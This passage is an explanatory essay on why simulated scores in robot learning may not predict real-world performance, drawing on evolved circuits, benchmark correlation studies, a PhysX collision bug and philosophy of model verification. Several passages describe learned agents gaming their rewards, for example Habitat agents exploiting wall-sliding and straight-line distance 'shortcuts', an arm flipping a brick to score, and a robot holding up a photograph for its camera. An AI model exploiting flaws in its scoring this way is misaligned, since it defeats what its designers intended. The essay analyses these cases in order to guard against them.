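All of these "real" environments were simulations, mostly running in MuJoCo. The method collected a million steps in each of the four tasks. A physical robot receiving 50 commands per second would need about five and a half hours per task, and would spend much of that time seeking out the movements its simulator predicts worst, which for a legged robot are likely to include falls.

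### Video world models

A video world model predicts camera images instead of joint angles. It receives an image and the robot's commands and generates the frames that should follow. Much recent work uses such models to evaluate policies. The policy chooses an action based on a generated image, the model generates the next image, and the process repeats. At the end, a person or a vision-language model judges whether the robot succeeded.

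In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that this procedure preserved the ranking of policies. Their model reproduced the movements of robot arms well but was less accurate when an arm touched an object.

Later models agree more closely with physical trials, but some tests are more demanding than others. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares predicted and real success rates for six general-purpose policies, each in the same 90 sessions, and reports a correlation of 0.983 across the policies. However, the model received the actions each policy actually took, so the policies never had to react to the model's images. The test shows that the model could predict the results of given actions, but not that a policy would choose the same actions if it were responding to those images.

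Letting the policy react is harder, because one wrong image can change every later action. *Physical Canvas* (2026) does this with a model that predicts both touch and vision, and tests three policies on four tasks. The average correlation with real success rates was 0.602, and it rose to 0.885 when the researchers also used state data to supervise training.

A model's predicted success rates can correlate highly with the real rates and still be wrong. If three policies succeed in 10%, 30% and 50% of real trials and the model predicts 40%, 60% and 80%, the correlation is 1, but every prediction is 30 percentage points too high. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested overestimated success on the physical robot, though it had only five real runs for each policy and task.

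*DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause. Its baseline models often generated a successful outcome after a failed grasp. Based on the fitted line, they would assign a success rate of about 9% to a policy that never succeeded. Further training on this problem reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. These figures compare the models with a conventional simulator, so they do not measure agreement with physical trials.

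Models that generate false successes are riskier for training than for ranking. A policy trained in such a model could be rewarded for closing the gripper in a way that misses the object. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that even evaluation may fail when a policy enters new states or exploits a flaw in the model. The correlations above give little information about policies optimized against the video model, because none of the policies tested had been.

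Developers have nevertheless used video models to improve policies. Ctrl-World (2025) used its video model to generate attempts at new tasks, kept the successful ones and trained a policy to imitate them. The policy then did better on a physical robot. Imitating selected videos gives a policy less opportunity to exploit the model's flaws than reinforcement learning inside the model would, but the selection can still include attempts that would fail in reality.

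### Circuits evolved in hardware

Experiments that use no model show which problems remain when there are no simulated dynamics to get wrong. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design circuits on a reconfigurable chip, and measured each candidate's performance on the chip itself. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first such experiment, in which the task was to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one.

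Engineers would normally give such a circuit a clock or other timing components. The evolved circuit had none and used only a small corner of the chip. It relied on an electrical property of the silicon, possibly stray capacitance, that delayed signals by different amounts at different frequencies. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value.

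*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. The program connected ten transistors through a board of switches and measured the output for two milliseconds. Oscillation almost never arises by chance, so the fitness score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

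Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers. A track on the circuit board served as the aerial. The signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement for a good score.

The experiment used no simulator, so the circuit could not have exploited one. The radio waves and the amplified signal were real. The experimenters wanted a circuit that generated its own signal, but the fitness score did not require that. Testing on hardware removes errors in the dynamics, but the score is still a formula applied to a few measurements.

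Some evolved circuits also depended on the laboratory around them. One oscillator stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as a connection to ground, and failed without it. Swapping the transistors in a typical oscillator for nominally identical ones also changed its frequency by as much as 30%.

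These circuits depended on accidental features of one room and one set of parts, much as a simulator exploit depends on accidental features of a program. They also show an advantage of hardware over simulation. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because a programmer would have had to include the computers' radio emissions in advance. When they simulated the working oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

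### Reinforcement learning on physical robots

A robot that trains on its own hardware is subject to the real friction, motor delays and drops in battery voltage. Recent methods reduce how much practice it needs by starting from human demonstrations or a policy that already works.

In 2024, Jianlan Luo and colleagues trained robot arms on precise tasks, such as inserting a memory module into a computer's motherboard. A person took over when an arm got into difficulty. After roughly one to two and a half hours of physical practice on each task, the arms succeeded almost every time. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported a similar approach for a general-purpose policy. The robots practised tasks such as making espresso and assembling boxes, and learned from their own attempts and human corrections. This training roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest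 tasks.

Robots trained on physical hardware avoid the reality gap in training, but they still need a score. Luo's team used a network that classified camera images by whether the task was complete. Physical Intelligence had people label attempts as successes or failures, then trained a network on those labels to estimate how well an attempt was going. Both scores can be wrong about the physical result. An arm could learn to leave a module only partly inserted but positioned so that it looks fully inserted in the camera images, just as a simulated hand once learned to look as if it were holding an object.

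A policy trained on one robot can also overfit to that robot. If the robot's left gripper finger is slightly loose, the policy can learn to compensate, and may then do worse on a new machine or after a repair. Bird and Layzell make a similar point about organisms, which tend to specialize when their surroundings vary little. Engineers can vary the conditions by training on several robots in different rooms. This is the physical counterpart of domain randomization, but each additional variation requires another machine or setup, whereas in simulation it requires only a new random number.

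## Testing whether a simulated score predicts real performance

A team that trains a policy in a simulator instead of on hardware has only a simulated score until someone runs the policy on the robot. If the team has fifty policies to compare, it would rather not run them all. Roboticists have several ways to check how far they can trust the simulated score, and each can miss errors that another would catch.

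### Replaying recorded commands

The cheapest check needs only a recording of the real robot. The engineer puts the simulated robot in the same starting state, sends it the recorded commands, and compares the two paths. Aljalbout and colleagues define the *offline replay error* as the average squared difference between them:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2.$$

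System identification minimizes the same quantity, so a team that has just fitted its simulator should use fresh recordings for this test.

A large replay error is a strong sign of a large reality gap, but a small error is weaker evidence of a small gap because it covers only the states in the recording. For example, a recording of the slow push from the first section gives a replay error of zero even though the simulator has the wrong friction, which a recording of a strike would have revealed.

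The replay error can also make a simulator look worse than it is. The commands are fixed, so the simulated robot cannot correct errors as they arise. A legged robot replaying commands may tip over after a few steps because of tiny differences, even if the policy would have kept it upright by reacting to its sensors.

### Right order, wrong scores

Another check compares scores instead of paths. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC). The team runs n policies in both the simulator and the real environment. If policy i scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ on the robot, and $\bar s$ and $\bar r$ are the averages, then

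$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)^2}}.$$

This is the Pearson correlation. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, near 0 if the simulated and real scores have no linear relationship, and negative if policies that do better in simulation tend to do worse on the robot. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. The coefficient can also test other parts of a simulation. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) computes it across objects, comparing success rates on each simulated object with those on its real counterpart.

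As in the previous section's example, simulated scores can correlate perfectly with real ones and still all be too high. They can also be nearly right but in the wrong order. Here are five policies with invented success rates, in percent, and two simulators:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 82 | 68 |
| B | 64 | 86 | 67 |
| C | 66 | 90 | 66 |
| D | 68 | 94 | 65 |
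| E | 70 | 98 | 64 |
| SRCC | | 1 | −1 |

Simulator 1's scores are at least 20 points too high for every policy, but they rank the policies correctly. Simulator 2's scores are never off by more than 6 points, but they rank the policies in exactly the reverse order. Simulator 1 is therefore better for choosing which policy to use, while Simulator 2 is better for judging whether a robot will succeed at least 60% of the time.

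The correlation of −1 also makes Simulator 2 look worse than it is, since choosing its top policy lowers real success by only 8 points. SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks from 2024 for evaluating real-robot policies, therefore also uses a measure that weights each ranking mistake by the gap between the two policies' real performance.

### A few dozen real trials

Any correlation between simulated and real performance depends on real success rates, which are usually estimated from few trials. If a policy succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from about 40% to 90%. Suppose one policy has a true rate of 70% and another 80%, and each gets 30 trials. The weaker policy will come out ahead about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need around 290 trials of each policy. At six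 minutes per trial, the time Kadian and colleagues needed for their robot, testing both policies would take 58 hours.

A success rate also does not show how the robot fails. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that two policies with the same rate may differ greatly in robustness, and that some failures are much more serious than others. They add that the rate is most informative when trials start from properly randomized conditions.

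### Agents that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues tested the simulator Habitat with LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The robot had to stop within 20 cm of a given point in a room. They set out cardboard obstacles in three arrangements, scanned each in 3D, and loaded the scans into Habitat. Nine trained models then made 405 runs in the real room and 405 matching runs in the simulated one.

They used two scores, the success rate and SPL, which also rewards short routes. A failed run has an SPL of 0, and a successful run's SPL is the length of the shortest route divided by the distance travelled.

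With simulator settings much like those of a public 2019 competition, nearly every model succeeded in almost all its simulated runs, but real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real results (SRCC) was 0.18 for success rate and 0.603 for success weighted by path length (SPL). The simulated SPL scores ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

Part of the problem was that the simulated agent slid along walls, as characters do in many video games, while the real robot stopped when its bumper touched something. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line cut through an obstacle. The agents learned to exploit this by taking "shortcuts" that measured shorter than the shortest possible route.

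Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off, at eleven levels of random error in the agent's movements. The correlation was highest with no sliding and no movement error. In that setting, the SRCC rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of misordered pairs fell to 5.

That improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because they picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine models on which they report the result. Simulating perfect movement gave the best predictions, which is odd because real wheels slip. They suggest this happened because their model of movement errors did not match the robot's actual errors.

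They write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but their results show less harm than that. The three models trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 on the robot, and the six trained without it averaged 0.55. The three also trained without movement errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding, but it suggests that sliding inflated the simulated scores more than it harmed performance on the robot. One of the three scored 0.80 in simulation with sliding, 0.44 in simulation without it, and 0.58 on the robot.

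### Newer benchmarks

How well a simulated benchmark predicts real performance depends heavily on how closely it matches the real task. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compares image-processing networks that robots use for tasks such as opening a drawer. Scores on CortexBench, a general simulated benchmark, had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.475 with real performance. Scores from simulations of the actual robot tasks had a correlation of 0.895.

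RoboArena, a 2025 project that tests general-purpose policies at several institutions, has made more real trials available for comparison with simulation. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares its simulated picking tasks with 752 RoboArena trials and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing tasks were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

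RoboDojo, another 2026 benchmark, has seven tasks that exist both in simulation and on real robots. Zhou and colleagues ran eight models on the simulated versions and compared the results with RoboDojo's public real-robot scores. The Spearman correlation was 0.81. That is useful for separating strong models from weak ones, but a model's simulated success rate could be far from its real one. X-VLA succeeded in 15.8% of simulated trials and 3.3% of real ones, while InternVLA-A1 succeeded in 2.1% of simulated trials and 7.2% of real ones.

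### Cans thrown out of baskets

Zhou and colleagues found a fault that made good policies look worse than they were, unlike sliding, which made agents look better. It affected RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX. In one trial, a policy called LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. Within one physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s with no part of the robot touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

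A video shows the can flying but not what launched it, because the launch happens between two camera frames. The researchers therefore built SimuGuard, which records the commands, the contacts and the motion of every object at each physics step. It flags any object that, after a contact, starts moving faster than gravity or the robot could make it move. They call such an event an *artifact*.

SimuGuard then replays the trial to test whether the artifact determined the result. PhysX cannot exactly restore a saved state once objects are touching, so the tool rebuilds the scene and repeats every recorded command from the first step. An unmodified replay matches the recording bit for bit. For the test, the tool limits the speed at which PhysX can push the thrown object out of an overlap to 1 m/s, from 0.1 seconds before the artifact until 0.2 seconds after. Everything before the limit takes effect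 is identical, so any difference in the result comes from the limit.

This happened because PhysX detected an overlap that did not exist. In the can task, it typically reported that the can was about 21.5 mm inside the basket wall when the two were actually some 15 mm apart. Its solver then removed the whole supposed overlap in one step, which made the can shoot out.

To find the closest points of two shapes, PhysX builds triangles from the positions of their corners and discards any that are too flat to use. Version 5.3.1, which RoboTwin uses, treats a triangle with corners a, b and c as flat if

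$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23},$$

with lengths in metres. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so this rule discards every triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm², whatever its shape. The small pieces that make up a thin basket wall often produce such triangles. The program then stops too early, returns the wrong closest points, and can report the gap plus the thickness of the wall as an overlap.

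PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to $2^{-46}$. Zhou and colleagues ran the collision code on 20 recorded false contacts, and it reproduced all 20 with the old threshold and none with the new one. The depth of four genuine overlaps was the same with both thresholds.

The artifacts were concentrated in five tasks involving thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA failed 44 of its 260 trials on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. When SimuGuard replayed those 40 trials with the speed limit, 21 passed, so artifacts may not have caused all 40 failures. Another 19 trials had succeeded despite an artifact, as may happen when a thrown can lands back in the basket, and 10 of these failed on replay. With the limit, the success rate on these tasks rose from 83.1% to 87.3%. The limit changed none of the 133 artifact-free trials that the researchers used as a control.

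RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, even though the script has every object's exact position. In the can task, 22 demonstrations failed, 16 of them with an artifact. Of those 16, 13 succeeded with the limit applied. RoboTwin scores a policy only from starting positions where the scripted demonstration succeeds, so the fault also affected which trials counted.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues changed the threshold in the engine and ran new trials. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100, up from 89 in the original engine, and none of the new trials contained an artifact. The two sets shared 83 starting positions. LingBot-VA succeeded from eight of these only in the repaired engine and from two only in the original. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. Larger tests of a second policy, HyVLA, are more convincing, with successes rising from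 269 to 290 out of 300. On 39 other tasks, the repair made almost no difference to LingBot-VA.

The repair also changed how five models ranked against a physical two-armed robot:

| Model | Original engine (of 100) | Repaired engine (of 100) | Real robot (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 | 98 | 24 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 | 98 | 23 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 | 95 | 21 |
| HyVLA | 90 | 94 | 20 |
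| StarVLA | 60 | 71 | 10 |

The repair raised the Spearman correlation between simulated and real-robot scores from 0.40 to 0.97. The Pearson correlation was already 0.94 before the repair, but nearly all of that came from StarVLA, which was clearly the weakest everywhere. Without StarVLA, the pre-repair Pearson correlation falls to 0.10.

The 0.97 correlation is also fragile. HyVLA and LingBot-VLA differ by only one success on the real robot, and including HyVLA's 200 extra trials in the repaired engine moves it ahead of LingBot-VLA and lowers the correlation to about 0.87. The researchers also retrained each model on real demonstrations before the physical test, which used three tasks instead of five. The table therefore compares types of model more than individual policies.

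Other simulation errors hardly affected the results. In LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, 650 of 2,000 stored starting positions put objects partly inside the floor or a table. MuJoCo pushes the objects out, and they come to rest before the policy acts. On RoboDojo, correcting for artifacts did not change the ranking of the eight models, so something else must explain why simulation and reality disagree there. People also had to check the flagged trials on RoboDojo and the RoboLab benchmark, because fewer than a third of the flags were real artifacts.

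If a policy was not optimized in a simulator, an error in the simulator can lower its score as easily as raise it. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning in the original engine might learn to put cans down only where the fault does not occur, which would be useless on a real table.

### What happens after the test

The correlation between simulated and real scores depends on which policies are tested. The example in the third section had 1,000 policies, with simulator errors that varied as much as the real scores. The correlation is 0.71 across all of them but only about 0.3 among the top 1% in simulation, because those policies have similar simulated scores while their real scores still vary widely. A simulator that separates good policies from bad ones may therefore help little in choosing among the best.

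Further training is a more serious problem because the new policies may enter states the test never covered. If Kadian and colleagues had tested only agents that stayed well away from walls, the sliding rule would have had no effect and the simulator could have looked highly predictive. Training in it could then have produced agents that slid along the walls. Singh's audit in the previous section found a similar weakness in learned simulators.

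The same caution applies to high correlations from current benchmarks, including those for the video world models in the previous section. The 0.96 correlation for MolmoSpaces describes only the policies in that comparison. If a team trained a new policy in MolmoSpaces until it ranked first, its score could come from exploiting a fault in the simulator that none of the other policies had exploited. The team would have to test the policy on a real robot, and again after any further training.

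### Real trials inside the search

Some methods build these repeated tests into the search for a policy. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) describes the *transferability approach*, which Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux published the same year. An evolutionary algorithm searches for controllers in simulation, and the experimenters occasionally run one on the physical robot to measure how differently it behaves there. From these few trials, a regression model learns to predict the difference for controllers that have never run on the robot.

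The algorithm then searches for controllers that score well in simulation and have a small predicted difference. Both goals are necessary because a controller that does nothing also transfers perfectly. Of the four block policies in the first section, only the slow push meets both.

In one experiment, the chosen controller walked 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality, about 8% less. This result is consistent with the figures from Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis in the first section.

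Each new trial on the robot improves the predictions in the region the search has reached, which a single test at the start cannot do. But between trials the search relies on predictions of how well a controller will transfer to the robot, and errors in those predictions can favour a bad controller.

The method also cannot find a good movement that the simulator models incorrectly, such as the 1.72 m/s strike that suited the real table. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) likewise concludes that the model's accuracy still limits the result.

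### Less accurate models that control better

In a section called "Wrong Models, Better Controllers", Aljalbout and colleagues cite evidence that a more accurate simulator does not always produce a better controller. The evidence includes the experiments on choosing parameters mentioned in the fifth section, and a study in which models that were most accurate near high-scoring behaviour led to better control than models that were equally accurate everywhere.

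The sticky table from the second section shows how this can happen. Its friction rises with speed, but the simulator allows only a constant μ. Suppose an engineer records strikes at 1, 2 and 3 m/s. The value that best predicts all three distances is μ = 0.373. With that value, the simulator predicts that a strike at 1.91 m/s will send the block 50 cm, but the real block travels 58 cm.

Now suppose the engineer instead chooses μ = 0.310, the value that gives the best result on the task. With this value, the simulator gives a strike speed of 1.75 m/s, and the block stops on the mark. But the simulator's total squared error on the three recordings is nearly eight times as large, mainly because it predicts the hardest strike badly. That error doesn't affect the result because the task never requires a strike at 3 m/s.

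A simple model can match a complicated world over a small range of conditions, ideally those in which the robot will operate. Average accuracy is therefore a poor goal when a model cannot be right everywhere. But to know which errors matter, the engineer has to know roughly what the final policy will do before training has produced it. This is another reason to repeat the fitting loop from the fifth section as the policy changes.

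A model fitted to one task can also be worse for another. If the designer moves the mark to 120 cm, the strike chosen in the simulator with μ = 0.310 falls 19 cm short, while the one chosen with μ = 0.373 misses by 3 cm.

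## Why a model cannot establish its own match with the world

Every check in the previous section needed data from the physical robot, either from a new trial or an old recording. A better simulator can reduce the number of trials but cannot replace them all. The reason applies to other kinds of models too, and people who worked on weapons software and groundwater forecasts had described it before robot learning became common.

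### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The people who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for.

Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a mathematical proof that the software was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof compares two formal descriptions, a *specification* of what the software should achieve and a *program* that lists the steps. It shows that any machine that follows the program will meet the specification. But designers base both on the same model of the world. If they leave the moon out of the program, they will probably leave it out of the specification too, and the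 proof will still succeed.

A much simpler specification can also miss its author's intention. Suppose it asks for two numbers whose product is a given number C. A program that always answers 1 and C meets it. If the author then rules out 1, the program can answer −1 and −14 when C is 14. Smith thinks computer scientists should describe proofs that a program meets its specification as proofs of "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

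Training in a simulator has a similar structure. The reward is the specification, the policy is the program, and the optimizer searches for a policy that meets the specification. All of this is expressed in the simulator's variables. Smith points out that running any simulation tests how a program fits a model, but not how the model fits the world. Logicians have a precise theory of the first relation, called *model theory*, but Smith wrote in 1985 that nobody had a theory of the second.

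Models have to leave things out to be usable, but actions take place in the world itself, including the parts the model omits. Smith's example is an industrial robot that builds a three-dimensional model of a wheel on a conveyor belt and then reaches for the wheel. Its claws close on the actual wheel or miss, and cameras or force sensors can then show how good the model was. Learning from the result requires suitable sensors, some means of revising the model, and mistakes small enough to recover from.

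### The argument in steps

Write $J_s(\pi)$ for a policy's return in the simulator and $J_r(\pi)$ for its return on the robot.

1. Training establishes that the policy does well in the simulator, for example that $J_s(\pi) \ge 90$.
2. This is a fact about a computer program, and it would be true even if nobody had built the robot.
3. To conclude anything about the robot, the engineer needs another premise, such as $|J_s(\pi) - J_r(\pi)| \le 5$. The two premises together give $J_r(\pi) \ge 85$.
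4. The added premise compares the simulator with a physical machine, so computing inside the simulator cannot establish it.
5. Its support has to come from measurements, trials on hardware, or experience with similar machines.

The simulation lemma in the third section does not avoid this problem. It derives the added premise from ε, the simulator's largest error, but ε also compares the simulator with the world. Realizability is another premise of the same kind.

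The comparison also depends on already knowing what the variables stand for. In the block example, the program calculates how far something travels while it slows at a constant rate μg. With μ = 0.38, that rate is 3.7 m/s², the same as the acceleration due to gravity on Mars. So the program describes a ball thrown straight up on Mars just as well, until the ball stops rising. For a starting speed of 1.98 m/s, the calculated distance is 53 cm in both cases.

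Renaming the program's variables from "block" to "ball" would not change its results. The program represents a block because an engineer measured a particular table, pointed a camera at a particular piece of wood, and connected the speed variable to a particular robot arm.

### Adding a model of the error

An engineer who doubts that the friction coefficient μ is 0.4 can include the possible error in the model by allowing a range of values, as in domain randomization, and then prove a limit on how far a strike will miss for any μ in that range. The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover a table whose μ is outside the range.

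So the engineer needs a reason to trust the range. Suppose measurements of 20 tables gave friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.5. If the next table comes from the same supply, each of the 21 tables is equally likely to be the most slippery or the roughest, so the chance that the next one falls outside the measured range is 2 in 21, or about 10%. The engineer now has a probabilistic model of the error, but it assumes that the tables come from the same supply, and the engineer cannot tell from the 20 old measurements whether the supplier has started waxing them.

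An even larger model could include the chance that the supplier changes the finish, but someone would have to justify that estimate as well. The larger models are still useful, because a range based on 20 tables is much better than a guess. At some point, though, the engineer has to rely on experience or measure the next table.

Frigg and Smith (2015) (a different Smith) raise a similar problem in climate science. All current climate models share some systematic errors, and Frigg and Smith see little reason to expect that post-processing can correct for the consequences in projections of the future. Agreement between models is weak evidence against a shared error. In robotics, three physics engines that all leave out the battery will all predict a jump that the real robot is too weak to make.

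### When a wrong model fits all the data

Recordings from the world are therefore essential, but a good fit to them does not prove that a model is correct. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, if "verify" means showing that it is true. They were responding to claims that scientists had "verified" or "validated" the models used for decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste.

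Their main reason is that natural systems are open. A prediction always depends on further assumptions about the measurements, the inputs and whatever the model leaves out. If the prediction fails, it may be hard to tell what is wrong. If it succeeds, a different model might have made the same prediction, or two errors may have cancelled out.

The block shows how errors can cancel. The simulator has a μ of 0.4 and the real table has 0.3, as before. Suppose the real arm is also weak and strikes at only 87% of the commanded speed, and the simulator doesn't model this. The lower speed shortens the slide by a quarter, and the lower friction lengthens it by a third. The two effects cancel at every speed, so an engineer could run a thousand test strikes and find no error. If someone then repairs the arm, the block will slide 67 cm when the simulator predicts 50 cm.

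Oreskes and colleagues also criticize a common way of testing groundwater models. Modellers tune the model to one part of the data and compare it with the rest. The match is usually poor, so they tune the model again, this time using the data meant to test it. Robot teams can make the same mistake by repeatedly correcting a simulator with the recordings they had set aside to test it.

A model that matches past data can still fail at forecasting. Five studies checked the predictions of earlier models that had matched past data, and none of the models had forecast the future accurately, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not anticipated a change in it. The five studies are a small sample from one field.

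Oreskes and colleagues argue that data can still *confirm* a model to a degree, and that more varied tests give more support. That is reasonable, but their point about verification applies to every general claim about nature, so it cannot help an engineer decide which of two imperfect simulators is good enough to train a walking robot.

### Good enough for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, starts from that paper and argues that scientists should ask whether data support the claim that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Asking whether data confirm the model itself makes little sense, because scientists usually know from the outset that some of its assumptions are false. Parker (2009) had already argued this about climate models in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*.

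On this account, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given context if people who use it in that context are very likely to achieve the purpose. The context includes the users, their method and their circumstances. For example, a storm-surge model might be adequate for trained forecasters who want to know whether the sea will exceed a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. The same model could fail if the forecasters estimated the starting conditions by a different method and one of the model's simplifications amplified the errors in those estimates.

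Attention to method is useful in robot learning because a simulator can be adequate for comparing finished policies but inadequate for training a new one, which may learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

Parker says people can test a model's adequacy by inspecting how it is built, testing its components, or trying it directly for the intended purpose. Direct tests are easy to interpret. If a robot walks 300 times without falling, its true rate of falls is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided that future walks resemble the test walks. Some purposes allow only indirect tests. To avoid waiting for a reactor leak, scientists test a model of how the radioactive material would spread by using other materials in other places. If the reactor stands among hills and the tests were on flat ground, success in the tests only weakly supports using the model for that reactor.

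Parker's account answers Oreskes and colleagues on one point, because it doesn't require a model to be true. A model's errors matter only if they affect its intended use. A simulator with the wrong friction can be adequate for pushing a block slowly. But whether a model serves its purpose depends on the world, so adequacy needs outside evidence just as accuracy does. Parker's account reduces how much of the model has to match the world, but the five steps above still apply to that part.

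When other scientists proposed that a waste-disposal model need only be adequate for showing compliance with regulations, Oreskes and colleagues replied that the regulations themselves might be inadequate. A similar problem arose when a robot arm was rewarded for grasping a brick according to the height of a point on the brick, and it earned the reward by flipping the brick. The simulator may have been entirely adequate for predicting that height, but the height was a poor measure of grasping.

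It can also be unclear whose purpose counts. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor tool when some people produce the data and others use them. Robot simulators involve a similar division of labour. Developers built PhysX mainly for games, a benchmark team chose its settings, and other teams then tested policies in the benchmark. The faulty collisions that SimuGuard traced may have mattered little for games but a great deal for testing policies.

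### Goals about the environment

The same questions arise in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Jessica Taylor and colleagues asked how to build a system that pursues a goal about the state of its environment and not just its sensory data, an open problem they called environmental goals.

Suppose a robot can push a block to a mark, which works 90% of the time, or hold a photograph of a block on the mark in front of its own camera, which always produces the right image. If its score depends on the camera image, the photograph has an expected score of 1 and pushing has 0.9. If the score depends instead on the robot's prediction of where the block will be, pushing has 0.9 and the photograph has 0. To be scored this second way, the robot needs a model that distinguishes a photograph from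 a block, and its goal is then a formula over that model's variables.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc described how, when a system's model changes, its goal may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. The first model of the block might have a single number for its position, while a better one represents thousands of small pieces that can separate. If the block breaks and half of it lands on the mark, the old goal doesn't specify a score. De Blanc proposed finding a mapping between the two models' states that makes the models behave as similarly as possible, and using it to translate the goal into the new model. This could preserve a sound goal. But the mapping only relates one model to another, so if the old variable tracked the wrong object, the new goal will too.

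*The Moonrise Problem*, an online essay that replies to Smith, agrees that program verification could not have dealt with the moon. But it is more hopeful, claiming that people could in principle prove that a warning system will keep working in situations nobody planned for. The essay describes a hypothetical machine-learning system of the future, trained on many kinds of data, from radar readings to newspaper headlines. The system has to meet two separate requirements. It must predict new data well, and some variable inside it must match the human concept of a nuclear exchange.

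The essay's answer to the second requirement is a hoped-for theorem that very different systems, including human brains, will represent the same real pattern with the same separate variable. But it acknowledges that a concept can stop applying. If manufacturers start building a continuous range of vehicles between cars and trucks, neither word fits the new ones. The system might detect this and call in a person.

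The essay presents this as a sketch whose list of conditions may be incomplete, and nobody has the theorem yet. The sketch also assumes its first requirement, that the system predicts the real world well even in new situations, which is most of what Smith said a proof cannot provide. The theorem would connect a variable in a machine to a human concept, which would be real progress on reference, but we would still need evidence from the world to show that the machine's predictions match it.

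### Safety proofs and world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, makes a larger proposal that relies more explicitly on a model of the world. The proposed systems have three parts: a *world model* that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

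The specification might be that the block must not slide off the table, whose edge is 80 cm away. If the world model allows any μ from 0.3 to 0.5, a strike at 1.92 m/s sends the block at most 62.5 cm, and the verifier can prove the strike safe. On a table with μ = 0.2, the same strike would send the block 94 cm, so it falls off.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. He added that the most worrying threats involve physical systems that are too complex to model and whose starting conditions are too hard to measure. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to critics in 2025 that the guarantees are meant to be quantitative and to depend on stated assumptions, not to promise certainty.

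Dalrymple and colleagues also state that the guarantee is relative to the world model, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks. A world model can include a range of values for μ, and the true value only has to fall within that range. If the range extends down to 0.2, the verifier has to reject every strike faster than 1.77 m/s, and the guarantee then covers the slippery table. Engineers can also change the world to make the assumptions easier to satisfy. If they bolt a strong rim to the edge of the table, the proof can leave out friction.

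A valid proof also helps engineers locate a fault. If the block falls off anyway, one of the assumptions must be wrong. Ladkin later called Smith's conclusion about verification "drastic", but Smith also writes that proofs are very useful because they force designers to spell out their model, which often uncovers bugs.

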